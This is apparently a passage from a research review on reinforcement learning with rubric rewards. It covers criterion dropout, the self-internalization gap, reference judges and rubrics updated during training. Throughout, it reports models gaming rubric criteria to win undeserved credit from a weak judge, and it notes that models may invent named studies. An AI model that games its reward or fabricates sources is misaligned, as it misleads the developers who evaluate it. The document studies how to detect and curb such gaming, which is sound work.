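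The idea is that a trick aimed at one criterion no longer pays every time. A model that opens every answer with a neat list might always satisfy "well organized," but at a dropout rate of 50% the list earns credit only about half the time. Genuine improvements on a criterion also go unrewarded half the time, so dropout doesn't change the average incentive. It adds noise, and it adds more for responses that depend on a single criterion:

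$$\text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k l_k^2$$

Here $f$ is the dropout rate and $l_k$ is a response's lead over its group's average on criterion $k$, in weighted points. The formula assumes that the method drops each criterion independently. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. At a dropout rate of 50%, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the lead's standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than a trick that raises one criterion. The researchers treat this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

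Qwen3 models of three sizes were trained on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. The test questions came from other datasets. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked near step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak.

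The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

| Subject and model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
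| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain was 7 points, in science. The medical gains are less certain. The researchers repeated only one of these dropout runs, the medical run with the 4-billion-parameter model and 50% dropout, and it scored 23.1 the second time, about the same as without dropout. Higher dropout rates can also lower scores. At 60%, the largest model's medical score was 27.7, slightly below its score without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

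At step 600, the largest model trained without dropout got credit from the training judge for 41.5% of medical criteria and 43.4% of science criteria that the stronger judge rejected. With 50% dropout, these figures fell to 37.9% and 34.7%. The researchers don't break undeserved credit down by type of criterion, but they do report the stronger judge's pass rates for each type:

| Type of criterion | No dropout | 50% dropout |
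|---|---|---|
| Medicine: awareness of context | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Medicine: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| Science: comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |

The training judge's overall pass rate hardly changed, so it probably gave the most undeserved credit on criteria that require analysis or attention to the user's situation. If it was easiest to fool on these criteria, depth in essays would be hard to reward reliably.

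Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because a trick can keep earning credit from the copy that remains. If two criteria measure the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, but the 2.8 came from the second of two runs of each method, and in the first runs block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

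The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout. In science, the largest model peaked at 67.5 without dropout, but averaged 57.4 late in training with 50% dropout. A developer who could recognize the peak would therefore do better to stop there than to use dropout and keep training.

Dropout also suits long rubrics better than short ones. The training rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria, but the redesigned essay reward has only accuracy and depth besides the minimum standards. Ignoring depth at some steps would reward shallow essays. The minimum standards should probably apply at every step. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but haven't tried it.

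### Knowing when to stop

The most direct way to detect a model exploiting the rubric is to have reference judges score its responses at regular intervals and check whether their scores fall while the training judge's keep rising. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate can then identify the criteria responsible. This approach requires many calls to expensive judges.

To find damage to qualities the rubric leaves out, a developer also needs judges to compare the starting and trained models' responses without seeing the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed judges each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it was the same both times. Using judges from two model families is a sensible precaution, because that study's two judges disagreed sharply about whether its science answers had improved.

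Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge, called the self-internalization gap. It measures how differently the model writes when it can see the rubric and when it can't. The model first writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The developer then calculates how likely the model would have been to write those same responses with the rubric in view and with it hidden:

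$$\text{gap} = \text{average log-probability, rubric hidden} - \text{average log-probability, rubric visible}$$

Both averages are taken over tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the responses with the rubric visible. If the averages are −1.1 with the rubric hidden and −0.8 with it visible, the gap is −0.3. If the hidden-rubric average later rises to −0.9 and the other stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which suggests that the model has learned to write as the rubric requires without seeing it.

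In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak training judge, the gap came closest to zero midway through training and then levelled off or widened again, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The gap's best point was always within 100 steps of the reference score's peak.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that rise for most of a run and then flatten will be highly correlated. The timing is better evidence, although 100 steps is a wide margin in runs of about 475. The gap also can't detect displacement. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept closing until the end, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The gap is therefore an easy way to tell when to start checking more carefully, but it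 can't replace comparisons by judges who don't see the rubric.

### Rubrics that change during training

A developer can also change the rubric as the model improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out that a fixed rubric can be too strict at first, giving every response a similarly low score. Later, its criteria may saturate or the model may find loopholes in them.

Li and colleagues update the rubric by comparing the model's highest-scoring response to each prompt with a reference response that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. An AI judge checks whether the model's response meets each criterion as genuinely as the reference does. If not, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick the model used, and any response that breaks the rule loses its entire reward. If the judge finds no trick, it identifies the most important difference in quality between the two responses and turns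 that into a sharper criterion.

In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script." The model wrote Python code, so the judge added a rule that the script had to be for a broadcast. In another, the model discussed the effects of music on plants in general terms, and the judge changed the criterion to require at least two named studies. The broadcast rule closes a loophole, but the requirement for named studies could open one, because a model can invent them.

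They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000 general requests and measured how often Gemini 3 Pro preferred its responses to GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, this win rate peaked near step 100 and then fell. Adding two general rules against gaming delayed the decline until about step 220. When the rubric was updated during training, the win rate was still rising at step 300, when it reached 47%.

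The reference responses were essential. Stronger AI judges agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about gaming when it had them, and 65.3% when it didn't. Updating the rubric without them also produced a worse model than leaving the rubric alone. The model trained with the updated rubric scored 77.4 on the same instruction-following test, compared with 81.2 for the one trained with the fixed rubric.

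Other methods update rubrics differently. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, adds rules that penalize new forms of gaming as they appear, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports an average gain of 2.0 points over fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1.

Another survey, *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), lists the drawbacks of updating the rubric as less stable training, more computation and the work of coordinating the rubric with the model. *AMARIS* (2026) treats saturation as a reason to update but warns against drastic changes while the model is learning well. Updates also make the training score hard to interpret. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the score dipped around steps 100 and 200, partly because the criteria had become stricter. A developer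 therefore needs a fixed test to tell whether the model is still improving.

Finding a suitable reference essay is another problem. An AI judge that compares every essay with one by GPT-4.1 may mistake an unusual argument for a weakness. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by letting the judge also turn the strengths of the model being trained into criteria, but they didn't test the method on essays.

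### Which advice researchers have tested on writing

Much of this advice comes from tasks where factual content matters more than style:

| Advice | Tasks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combine judged quality with program checks | Writing and instruction following | AI judges and some human readers |
| Group criteria and add failure clauses | Writing, medicine, science and dialogue | AI judges |
| Combine several judges by confidence | Medicine and science | Benchmark scores |
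| Use dropout | Medicine and science | AI judges |
| Track the self-internalization gap | Medicine and science | AI judges |
| Update the rubric with reference responses | General requests | AI judges, with human checks of the updates |
| Look for the eight rubric problems | Several, including creative writing | Expert annotation of rubrics, with no training |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most direct test of how rubric structure affects writing. For a 4-billion-parameter model, rewriting the criteria into groups with failure clauses raised the WritingBench score to 67.1, 2.5 points higher than with a weighted sum. On a separate creative writing test, the score rose from 35.0 to 37.7. These scores are averages over three training runs, and the rewritten groups did better in every run.

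Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them showed no clear benefit for writing. In a separate check of how well the texts suited the request, this grouping scored 59.9 and the weighted sum scored 58.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The rewritten groups scored 64.1, and using a single overall score for the original rubric raised the result to 66.0, though each figure comes from one training run. A developer who can't rewrite a rubric could reasonably start with an overall score.

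No people read those texts, so a developer training on essays should pay people to compare some essays. If they preferred the trained model's essay in 60 of 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, just enough to suggest a real improvement. Asking them separately about accuracy, depth and style would also show whether one had improved at the expense of another.
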